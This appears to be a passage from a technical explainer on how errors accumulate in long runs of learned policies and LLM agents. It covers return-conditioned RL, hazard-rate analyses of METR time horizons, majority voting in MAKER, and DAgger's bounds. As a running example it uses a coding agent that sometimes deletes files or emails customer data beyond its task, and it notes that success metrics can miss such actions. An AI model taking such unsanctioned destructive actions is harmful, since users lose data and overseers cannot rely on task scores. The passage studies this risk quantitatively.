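More candidates can reduce the first term but not the second. The bound also does not cover a whole run, where chance events and verifier errors can accumulate.

The test of requests beyond the data used the hopper and walker2d medium-replay datasets with their highest-return runs removed. Doctor followed the requests more closely than a decision transformer did, and it tended to choose high-value actions when the request exceeded the remaining returns. In a separate test on the medium datasets, removing the verifier raised the average error from 12.0 to 28.6 points on walker2d, but only from 10.4 to 12.9 on hopper.

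### Requests that become unreachable during a run

A return that is achievable at the start of an episode can become impossible partway through. Ding, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models*, illustrate this with a robot climbing stairs. The operator asks for a return that the robot can earn by reaching the goal in time. The robot then makes one bad move and has a single step left, too few to reach the goal. The return-to-go still equals the full reward, and the training data do not contain this combination of state and request. Ding and colleagues call the network's behaviour on such an input undefined.

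The usual subtraction rule makes the problem worse as the run continues. Consider a 10-step task that pays at most 1 per step, with a requested return of 10. Suppose the policy earns nothing on the first step and 1 on each step after that. RvS divides the remaining request by the number of remaining steps, so its input changes as follows:

- After the first step, it must earn 10 in 9 steps, or 1.11 per step.
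- After five steps, it must earn 6 in 5 steps, or 1.2 per step.
- Before the last step, it must earn 2 in one step.

After one early mistake, the input moved further and further outside the training data, even though every later action was perfect. An initial request that is too high has the same effect without any mistake. With a request of 12, a perfect run reaches the last step with 3 of the request remaining. The common practice of requesting more than the theoretical maximum therefore relies on the policy tolerating or ignoring such inputs.

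Like Liu and colleagues, Ding and colleagues choose a new request at every step instead of subtracting rewards. Their model estimates the distribution of returns from the current state, and the program selects the highest return R that satisfies

P(return ≥ R | current state) ≥ δ

With δ = 0.1, the policy's estimated chance of matching or beating the requested return is at least 10%. After the bad move on the stairs, the request falls to a return the robot can still achieve. It can also rise. In tests with walker2d, the request usually started at a medium level while the robot stood still, and increased once the robot was moving well.

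On walker2d's medium-replay data, always asking for the highest recorded return scored 69.4, subtraction scored 72.2 and the adaptive request scored 80.6. On its medium-expert data, the three methods scored within 1.4 points of one another. Lowering δ improved the results in these tests, but too small a value again selects returns that the data barely support.

Ding and colleagues also prove that an exact version of the method never does worse on average than the behaviour policy. The same theorem limits how far the method's runs can depart from recorded behaviour, in terms of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The limit is −T ln δ, where T is the number of steps. When δ = 0.1, that is about 2.3 per step, or 230 over 100 steps, so the limit guarantees little on long tasks.

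Other systems also use the model to set the requested return. *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) describes a decision transformer that predicts a distribution of returns at each step and conditions its action on an optimistic value from that distribution. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) applies a similar idea to sending notifications. Its model predicts quantiles of the return-to-go from the history, so that the request stays close to the returns in the data.

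### Cases where extrapolation worked

Chen and colleagues found that requesting a return above the highest in the data improved play on some Atari games, including Seaquest. They concluded that a decision transformer can sometimes extrapolate. Nguyen and colleagues requested five times the highest recorded return on Seaquest and Qbert. With their remedy, RvS achieved returns well above the best in the data on both games, while plain RvS failed.

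The recorded play on these two games was poor, which left plenty of room for improvement. Beating the data also does not prove that the network generalized to the higher requested return, because a policy can outperform its demonstrators for other reasons, such as making fewer random mistakes when sampled at a low temperature.

A robotics experiment separates an unfamiliar requested number from unfamiliar behaviour. In *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models*, O'Mahoney, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a four-legged robot using a *diffusion model*, which produces a sequence of actions by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. Each training example had a label for how well the robot kept to a target speed over the next 50 steps. In one version the labels ranged from 0.07 to 0.68, and the operator requested 1.

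With the unfamiliar request, the policy earned an average reward of 0.83, up from 0.56 without a request. A version with labels rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for which the same request was familiar, earned 0.85. The first policy kept to the target speed almost as well as the rescaled version but was much less stable. Its measure of terminated runs was 0.57, compared with 0.16 for the rescaled version.

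The target speed in this test was the highest forward speed in the dataset, so although the label was outside the training range, the robot only had to produce behaviour that the data already contained. O'Mahoney and colleagues conclude that their model cannot extrapolate to maximise rewards outside the training distribution.

They also tested a second way of pushing a policy beyond its training, called *classifier-free guidance*. The network makes one prediction with the request and one without it, and the program combines them:

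guided prediction = (1 − λ) × prediction without request + λ × prediction with request

This λ is the guidance strength and is unrelated to the λ in trajectory weighting. At 0 the program does not use the request, and at 1 it conditions on the request in the ordinary way. Above 1 it exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the request. If the prediction for some quantity is 10 without the request and 12 with it, a strength of 2 gives 14, which is higher than both predictions.

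The robot performed best at guidance strengths between 1.5 and 2. Above 2, terminations increased quickly. A high guidance strength can therefore produce actions unlike any in the data, even when the label itself is familiar. This matters for robot policies that use labels such as "Advantage: positive", where an operator cannot request a higher label.

### What theory says about the cost of extrapolating

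*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses how the error grows when an operator asks a diffusion model for a higher reward. It studies single outputs, such as an image or a design, rather than sequences of actions in a changing environment. Each output is a list of D numbers, but realistic outputs lie in a much smaller space with d dimensions. In the main theorem, the reward increases linearly in one direction within that space, and outputs outside the space can lose reward.

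They split the possible shortfall between the requested reward, a, and the average reward obtained into three parts:

1. The model of the reward may be wrong, particularly for outputs unlike the labelled examples.
2. The diffusion model may generate the wrong mixture of realistic outputs.
3. It may generate unrealistic outputs, which can have much lower rewards.

In a special case where the spread of the data is known, the bound on the second part grows in proportion to the request a while a is below d. Once a is above d and the data cover the requested region poorly, it grows in proportion to a², so doubling the request quadruples the bound. The bound shrinks with the sixth root of the number of unlabelled examples, so halving it takes 64 times as many examples.

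Yuan and colleagues checked the pattern in a simulation with d = 16 and D = 64. The average reward at first rose almost in line with the requested reward, then peaked and fell as the outputs left the realistic space and moved further from the training distribution. In a test with an image generator, raising the requested reward made the images more colourful but eventually reduced their quality. The learned model's predicted reward kept rising, but the gap between it and the true reward widened. An operator who relied on the prediction would have underestimated the harm from a higher request.

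A test with sequences of actions showed a similar rise and fall. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) reproduced Decision Diffuser, a policy that generates a trajectory for a requested return and then works out the actions needed to follow it. The task was hopper with medium-expert data, where the theoretical maximum return is 400. The obtained return started to fall once the request passed 320. The paper's explanation is that, past this point, the harm from moving further from the training data outweighed the benefit of requesting a higher return.

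## How small per-step probabilities add up over a long run

A policy can fail even if it never receives an unusual request, because every step of a long run is another chance to go wrong. The coding agent described earlier makes 1,000 tool calls per run, each with a 0.1% risk of a stray deletion, so it averages one stray deletion per run. That average doesn't show how many runs contain at least one deletion.

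The easiest way to find out is to calculate the probability that nothing happens. The agent gets through one call without a deletion with probability 0.999, and through two with probability 0.999 × 0.999. It gets through all 1,000 with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The other 63% of runs contain at least one deletion. For a per-step rate ε and a run of T steps:

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

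Some of those runs contain several. About 37% of all runs have exactly one deletion, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

| Rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 6,931 steps |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 69,314 steps |

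The same figures recur along the diagonals because, when ε is small, the probability depends almost entirely on the product εT. A product of 1 gives 63%, whether it comes from 100 steps at 1% or 10,000 steps at 0.01%. When the product is far below 1, the probability nearly equals the product.

The *half-life* is the number of steps after which half of the runs have had an event. It is about 0.693/ε, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

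For an operator, small risks also add up across many short runs. If 1,000 users each run a session of ten calls, and each call has a 0.1% chance of deleting a file, each user has about a 1% chance of losing a file. Across all 10,000 calls, at least one deletion is almost certain.

### The longest run at a given reliability

The formula can also be turned around to find how long a run can be if it must succeed with probability s. This assumes that a single wrong action makes the run fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the result as:

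H = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(s) / ε

At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a policy can run for 693 steps with a 50% chance of success, 223 steps with an 80% chance, and only 10 steps with a 99% chance. The number of steps is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth makes each of these runs about ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks of short tasks therefore understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks small on a test of single steps, but it extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. Doubling the horizon from 64 steps to 128 requires raising accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and doubling it again requires 99.7%. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, but it still requires halving the error rate, which may not get any easier.

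These formulas assume that ε is the same in every run and at every step, and that errors are independent and permanent. Real agents violate all of these assumptions, and each violation affects the result differently.

### When some runs are riskier than others

Suppose file permissions prevent deletions in half of the coding agent's projects, and the deletion rate in the other half is 0.2% per call. The average rate is still 0.1%, but all of the protected runs and 13.5% of the others finish 1,000 calls without a deletion. That is 57% of all runs, compared with 37% if the rate were 0.1% in every project. If the agent keeps working after a deletion, it still deletes one file per run on average, but the deletions are concentrated in fewer runs.

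Because of this mixture, the agent can also appear to become more careful as it works, although its failure rate stays the same in every project. The *hazard rate* is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. At the first call, it averages 0.1% across all runs. After 1,000 calls, 88% of the remaining runs (those without a deletion) are in protected projects, so the average hazard rate across all remaining runs has fallen to 0.024%.

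Differences between steps have no such effect if every run has the same mix of steps. If safe calls alternate with calls that each have a 0.2% chance of failure, a run of 1,000 calls has 500 risky ones, and the chance that none of them fails is again about 37% (0.998^500).

Errors can also come in clusters. If an agent averages one file deletion per run but deletes files in bursts of five, it has one burst every five runs on average, and about 18% of runs contain any deletion. The chance of at least one error is at most εT, however the errors depend on each other, provided that ε is the overall rate at each step. Later sections cover the more serious problem of an early error that raises the error rate for the rest of the run.

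### Repairable mistakes and irreversible acts

Many mistakes are easy to undo. A programmer who mistypes a variable name sees an error message and fixes it. A simple model of such recovery has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a policy that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track, and one that is off track has a 20% chance of getting back on track.

In the long run, slips and recoveries balance. If x is the share of time on track, then 0.01x = 0.2(1 − x), which gives:

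x = recovery rate / (error rate + recovery rate) = 0.2 / 0.21 ≈ 95%

The policy gets close to this level within about ten steps and stays there. On average, it slips nine or ten times over 1,000 steps, and each slip lasts five steps. At step 1,000 it has about a 95% chance of being on track. The formula without recovery gives a success rate of 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

Recovery can fail in two ways. The policy may not notice its mistakes, which lowers the recovery rate. If that rate is 2% instead of 20%, the policy is on track only 67% of the time. The policy may also "correct" things that were right. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that prompting models to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and recommends counting spoiled answers as well as repaired ones. In the two-state model, a review that spoils a further 2% of correct states at each step, without repairing any more wrong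 ones, would reduce the time on track from 95% to 87%.

Some actions can't be undone, such as the coding agent emailing a customer's data to a stranger. The original formula gives the chance of at least one such action in a run, with ε as the rate of irreversible actions only. If backups cover 90% of the files the agent might delete, the rate of permanent losses is 0.01% per call, and 9.5% of 1,000-call runs lose a file for good. A policy can therefore be on track 95% of the time and still be unsafe to run unsupervised.

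### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

Yann LeCun used the accumulation formula to argue that *autoregressive* language models, which generate text one token at a time, have no future. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022. Sinha and colleagues cite slides he prepared for a debate in March 2023, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed."

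The argument is that each new token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and nothing can repair them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially with length. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, this probability halves about every 700 tokens, roughly a page of text, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct 0.005% of the time.

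The argument is one motivation for *energy-based models*, which LeCun favours. Miranda (2026) explains in *Why Energy-Based Models?* that such a model gives a single score to a whole sequence, so it does not choose tokens one at a time. However, turning these scores into probabilities requires adding up a term for every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of just ten tokens.

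Nobody disputes LeCun's algebra. The replies concern whether real systems satisfy its assumptions.

Many continuations are correct. A model that writes "suppose" where a human author would have written "assume" has not made an error. If it departs from the author's wording at 1% of tokens, it has almost no chance of reproducing a 1,000-token text exactly, but its version may be just as good. The relevant per-step error probability, e, is the chance of writing something from which no correct answer can follow, which is much smaller than the chance of differing from a human.

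**Models can correct themselves.** A model that reasons in writing can get an intermediate result wrong, check it and replace it. The chance of a correct final answer then rises as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula rules out. Sinha and colleagues tested how many numbers a model could look up in a list and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six when they had to answer directly. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, its error rate would have to be about 0.01% per number. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting errors rather than making fewer of them.

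A compiler or proof checker can reject a bad step, and the model can try again. If a checker catches 95% of wrong steps, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.05%, and the horizon becomes about 20 times as long. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker. He suggests testing whether the two-state model with recovery fits their success rates better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

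Errors in a proof or a program may be concentrated at the few tokens where a choice can ruin the result, since most tokens are nearly automatic. Miranda cites earlier research showing that success collapses with the number of steps that have to be combined, rather than with the raw number of tokens.

Concentrating errors in a few tokens does not by itself make a long answer more likely to be correct. If 990 of 1,000 tokens carry no risk of error and the other ten each have an error rate of 10%, the average error rate is 0.1% and the answer is correct with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. That is no better than if the errors were evenly spread. Concentration helps when a longer answer adds few error-prone tokens, or when developers can direct extra checking to those tokens. An answer twice as long with the same ten error-prone tokens would still be correct 35% of the time, whereas LeCun's formula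 gives about 14%.

Even where LeCun's assumptions hold, the limit on length in his formula depends on the per-step error probability e, which developers can reduce. Miranda hypothesizes that leading laboratories have reduced it with more data, computing power and further training, until the usable run length exceeded what most users need. His evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to supervise practically every step a model took, but by 2026 agents routinely completed long runs, with no fundamental change in the architecture.

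### Do real agents have a half-life?

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR runs each agent several times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a "two-hour horizon" is therefore predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

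Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, as measured by the time a human would take. METR's 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the one METR used, with one fewer free parameter.

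A constant hazard rate also fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Its March 2026 estimates, as given in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, were 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The first ratio is below the predicted 0.32 and the second is above it, which shows how much the ratio depends on the details of the analysis.

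A constant hazard rate fits a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, much less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. A constant hazard rate would have given an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

People don't fit the pattern either. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would reduce that to 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

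Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

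The difference matters most far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the two curves predict these success rates:

| Length of task | Constant hazard rate | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 5% |

METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task can be if an agent must complete it 99% of the time. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

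### What repeated runs add

A falling hazard rate in METR's data may have the same explanation as in the file-deletion example, where the safe projects made up more and more of the surviving runs. Some tasks may be harder than others that take people equally long. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever METR's curve seems to show a falling hazard rate, a mixture of tasks with constant rates could have produced exactly the same curve. So could a mixture in which the rate rises during every task.

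Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task help show how much its success depends on the task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate in that range therefore depended mostly on which task it got. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, it will succeed in both of two runs on a randomly chosen task about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if every task were a coin toss. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across METR's data as a whole, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. Independent runs would have had the same outcome in about 60%.

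Zhao devised a test of whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. If the rate falls, the second hour is easier than the first, so success on the two-hour task is more likely. If the rate rises, two successes on the one-hour task are more likely. Comparing the success curve for two runs with the curve for one should therefore show whether the rate rises or falls, provided that a longer task behaves like a continuation of a shorter one.

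None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older dataset, the test pointed to a rate that rises on average. The newer dataset gave a similar result for most of the leading models, but that result disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Where the result does hold, it could be because errors make later errors more likely, or because longer tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest.

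Another study that Zhao describes, by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, required an agent to succeed in all four runs. This made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. If the hazard rate were constant and the tasks equally difficult, the horizon would have been four times shorter.

Human minutes are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

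These problems have grown as agents have improved. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

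In November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

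METR's horizons are based on whether the agent has succeeded at the task by the end of the run, so an agent that makes ten mistakes and fixes them all counts as successful. So does one that deletes an unrelated file, if the deletion doesn't affect the score. The data are therefore weak evidence of how often agents take unwanted actions, and an agent with a long horizon could still take them often.

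### A million steps with a vote on each

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, left the model's error rate roughly as it was and corrected the errors at every step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of 0.1% per move, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 10^−456 without correction.

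MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but not the full history of the run. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program puts into the next prompt. In tests on single moves, the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

For each move, the program collects answers until one of them is ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, and all of its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability:

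P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At an error rate of 0.1%, the odds that a single answer is correct are 999 to 1. Requiring a lead of two votes (k = 2) squares these odds, to about a million to one, and requiring a lead of three (k = 3) cubes them, to about a billion to one. Over the whole puzzle, the chance of a perfect run would be 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3.

This is why the number of votes grows so slowly. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 1,000, so the run can be 1,000 times as long with the same overall reliability. For a probability δ of any error in the whole run, the required lead is approximately:

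k ≈ ln(T/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

With δ = 5%, a million steps need a lead of three votes, a billion need four and a trillion need five. The same rule applies to a less accurate model, but it needs more votes. For example, a model with a 10% error rate needs a lead of eight for a million steps. If the model is wrong more than half the time and always gives the same wrong answer, more votes make the result worse.

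Each vote must also cover only a small step. If each call produced a sequence of 1,000 moves with an error rate of 1% per move, only about one sequence in 23,000 would be completely correct, and the program would need a huge number of samples to find two that matched. Sinha and colleagues had each vote cover the whole sum, and found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of additions a model could complete in one turn.

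Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, because they estimated it would cost less than more capable models. With k = 3, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only the minimum three votes, but one took 18 rounds.

That move shows a weakness of the method, because errors are not fully independent. If they were, an error rate of 0.1% would make the first two votes both wrong on about one move in the whole puzzle. The number was much higher when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. The error rate jumped to around 10% once answers exceeded about 700 tokens, often because the model had got stuck in a confused line of reasoning. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and generated new ones, which removed many of the shared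 errors.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the votes as a form of redundancy and distinguishes them from debates between models, where one model's argument can lead another to a false answer. Separate votes avoid that problem, but copies of the same model can still share a misunderstanding.

The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Every move has a single correct answer, the current position contains all the information the model needs, and the researchers supplied the strategy. A coding agent may have several good next actions, so its program would need to recognise when two different answers are equivalent. Someone would also have to divide the project into small steps, and voting on the steps would not correct a mistake in that plan.

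Voting could still prevent many unwanted actions, because the program can compare proposals before it executes any of them. The number prevented depends on what causes the coding agent's 0.1% deletion rate. If every call has a 0.1% chance of a stray deletion, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the rate to about one in a billion. If the model instead always proposes deleting a file in one situation that makes up 0.1% of its calls, every vote in that situation will be for deletion.

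## How one error leads to the next when the policy leaves familiar states

The two-state model of recovery assumed a known chance of returning to familiar states at each step. For a cloned policy, that chance is hard to know in advance, because demonstrators rarely go off course and so provide few examples of how to recover.

Such a policy might err at 0.1% of steps near the centre of the lane, but at 5% once a first error has taken the car half a metre off course.

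### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this loop can grow with the square of the horizon. A simple task shows where the square comes from. The task pays 1 point per step until the first wrong action, and nothing from then on. The per-step error rate ε is the rate in states the expert visits. It applies until the first error, because until then the policy is still in such states. A first error at step t forfeits that step's point and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 points. Adding up the steps gives:

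expected loss ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is about 5 points. The exact figure is 4.9, because a run can have only one first error. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the expected loss to 18.8 points, almost four times as much, and a 1,000-step run loses 368 of its 1,000 points on average. If each error lost one point and had no later effect, the expected loss over 100 steps would be 0.1 points.

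The general theorem covers any task in which the policy loses between 0 and 1 point per step, and it limits the extra points lost to T²ε. This limit is about twice the figure above because ε is an average over the run, and the errors may all come early. If the policy has a 10% chance of an error at the first step and none afterwards, its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.1%, but it loses 10 points on average.

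The theorem makes no assumption about how the policy behaves after an error, so it covers the worst case. A policy with these numbers could lose anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points, and its error rate on the expert's states isn't enough to determine how much.

The loss can grow quadratically even if the policy never becomes less accurate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for sequence prediction. The formula applies to a model that has to write 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The model reads its last digit and switches to the other one, but fails to switch 0.1% of the time. After one failure it keeps switching correctly, but every digit is wrong until a second failure corrects the sequence. Over 100 digits, it gets 4.7 wrong on average.

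### Labelling the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the missing examples. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recorded runs.
2. The learned policy performs the task, including its mistakes.
3. The expert labels every state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
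4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

After the last round, the program keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take over for some of the steps in the early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise visit states that a better one will never reach. In the experiments, the simplest version, in which the expert takes control only in the first round, often worked best. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

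The guarantee for DAgger uses a different ε, the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself. If u is the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, then:

extra cost ≤ u T ε

This u measures *recoverability*. A car that has drifted half a metre from its lane has a small u, because a good driver can bring it back in a few seconds. If each recovery loses the equivalent of five steps, a 100-step run with an error rate of 0.1% loses at most 0.5 points. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, because even an expert can't return the car to the road once it has gone over, and the bound is then quadratic again.

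Recoverability depends on the task and the expert. Even when a task is easy to recover in, a cloned policy can fail to recover because it was never shown how. DAgger's labels help most in this case. Since u includes only the task's costs, a permanent deletion that leaves the score unchanged counts as perfectly recoverable.

DAgger trains one network to be accurate in a wider range of states, so its ε may be higher than the cloned policy's ε on the expert's states. The theorem compares the final policy with the best single policy for all the collected data, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. If no policy in the class can imitate the expert well across those states, the guarantee will be weak.

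The labels can also be hard to get. A human driver has to say how to steer in a situation they didn't create, often without feeling the car move. Nobody can ask the people who wrote a language model's training text how they would have continued the model's draft, although a stronger model could provide the labels instead.

### When a longer run does no extra harm

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as the main reason to prefer methods like DAgger to behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues re-examined this reasoning in 2024 by measuring errors with the log loss over a whole run.

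Take an expert who always chooses the same action in the same state. The log losses on a run add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would have made every one of the recorded choices. If the average total per run is L, it follows that:

P(the policy acts as the expert would for the whole run) ≥ e^(−L)

With L = 0.1, the policy acts as the expert would at every step in at least 90% of its runs. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its average return is at most 0.1 below the expert's, even if every run with a deviation gets a return of 0. Both bounds hold whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

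L, the total error over a run of T steps, would grow with T if the error rate per step stayed the same. But longer runs also supply more training examples. With n recorded runs, there are nT examples, and if the same parameters choose the action at every step, all of those examples help to train them. When the error rate per step falls in proportion to 1/(nT), L is proportional to 1/n and doesn't depend on T.

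Foster and colleagues turned this into a theorem. With high probability, the shortfall in return is at most a constant times

R × ln(number of candidate policies) / n

where R is the highest possible return. T appears nowhere in the formula, but it can come back in through each of the theorem's conditions. If the program trained a separate policy for every step, the logarithm would grow in proportion to T. If the task paid up to 1 point per step, R would equal T, and the shortfall in points would grow linearly. The candidate policies must also include the expert's own.

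This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound of T²ε. For a policy with a fixed error rate ε per step, the bound grows quadratically with task length T. Training a new policy on longer demonstrations each time can reduce ε, and if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/(nT), the bound grows only in proportion to T/n.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They cloned experts from different numbers of recorded runs at several horizons and scaled the returns to make the results comparable. For a given number of runs, a longer horizon did not increase the shortfall. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, methods that query the expert cannot improve on the guarantee for cloning. DAgger's advantage must therefore come from features of the particular problem, such as easy recovery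 combined with a suitable class of policies.

Experts who act at random are an exception. At the junction where drivers go left 70% of the time, suppose that going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. The drivers average 0.7, and a clone has to estimate that proportion from the log. With n recorded passes, its typical error is √(0.21/n), which is 0.046 for 100 passes and 0.0046 for 10,000. A hundred times as much data reduces the error only tenfold, whereas with a predictable expert it would reduce the upper limit on the shortfall a hundredfold.

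For random experts, the bound on the scaled shortfall still doesn't depend on the horizon, but it shrinks only as 1/√n. If the return can be as large as T, the number of runs needed to keep the shortfall below a fixed number of points can grow with T², compared with T for a predictable expert. The people who wrote a language model's training text are random experts in this sense, because the same opening can continue in many ways.

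### When no available model matches the expert

The hardest condition to meet is that the candidate policies include the expert's. Rohatgi and colleagues examined *misspecification*, where this condition is not met.

Suppose a faulty sensor recorded every left turn as a right turn, and every right turn as a left, in 1% of a driving log's runs. A network that received the whole history could recognise such a run after its first turn. A network that receives only the current camera image cannot. To minimise the log loss, it gives the reversed action a probability of 1% at every turn in every run. This is the correct frequency for a single turn, but it produces the wrong kind of run:

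| Turns in a run | Recorded runs with no reversed turn | Policy's runs with no reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.004% |

A network with the same limited input could match 99% of the recorded runs, at any length, by never reversing a turn. But that network would give zero probability to actions in the log, which makes its loss infinite, so training rules it out.

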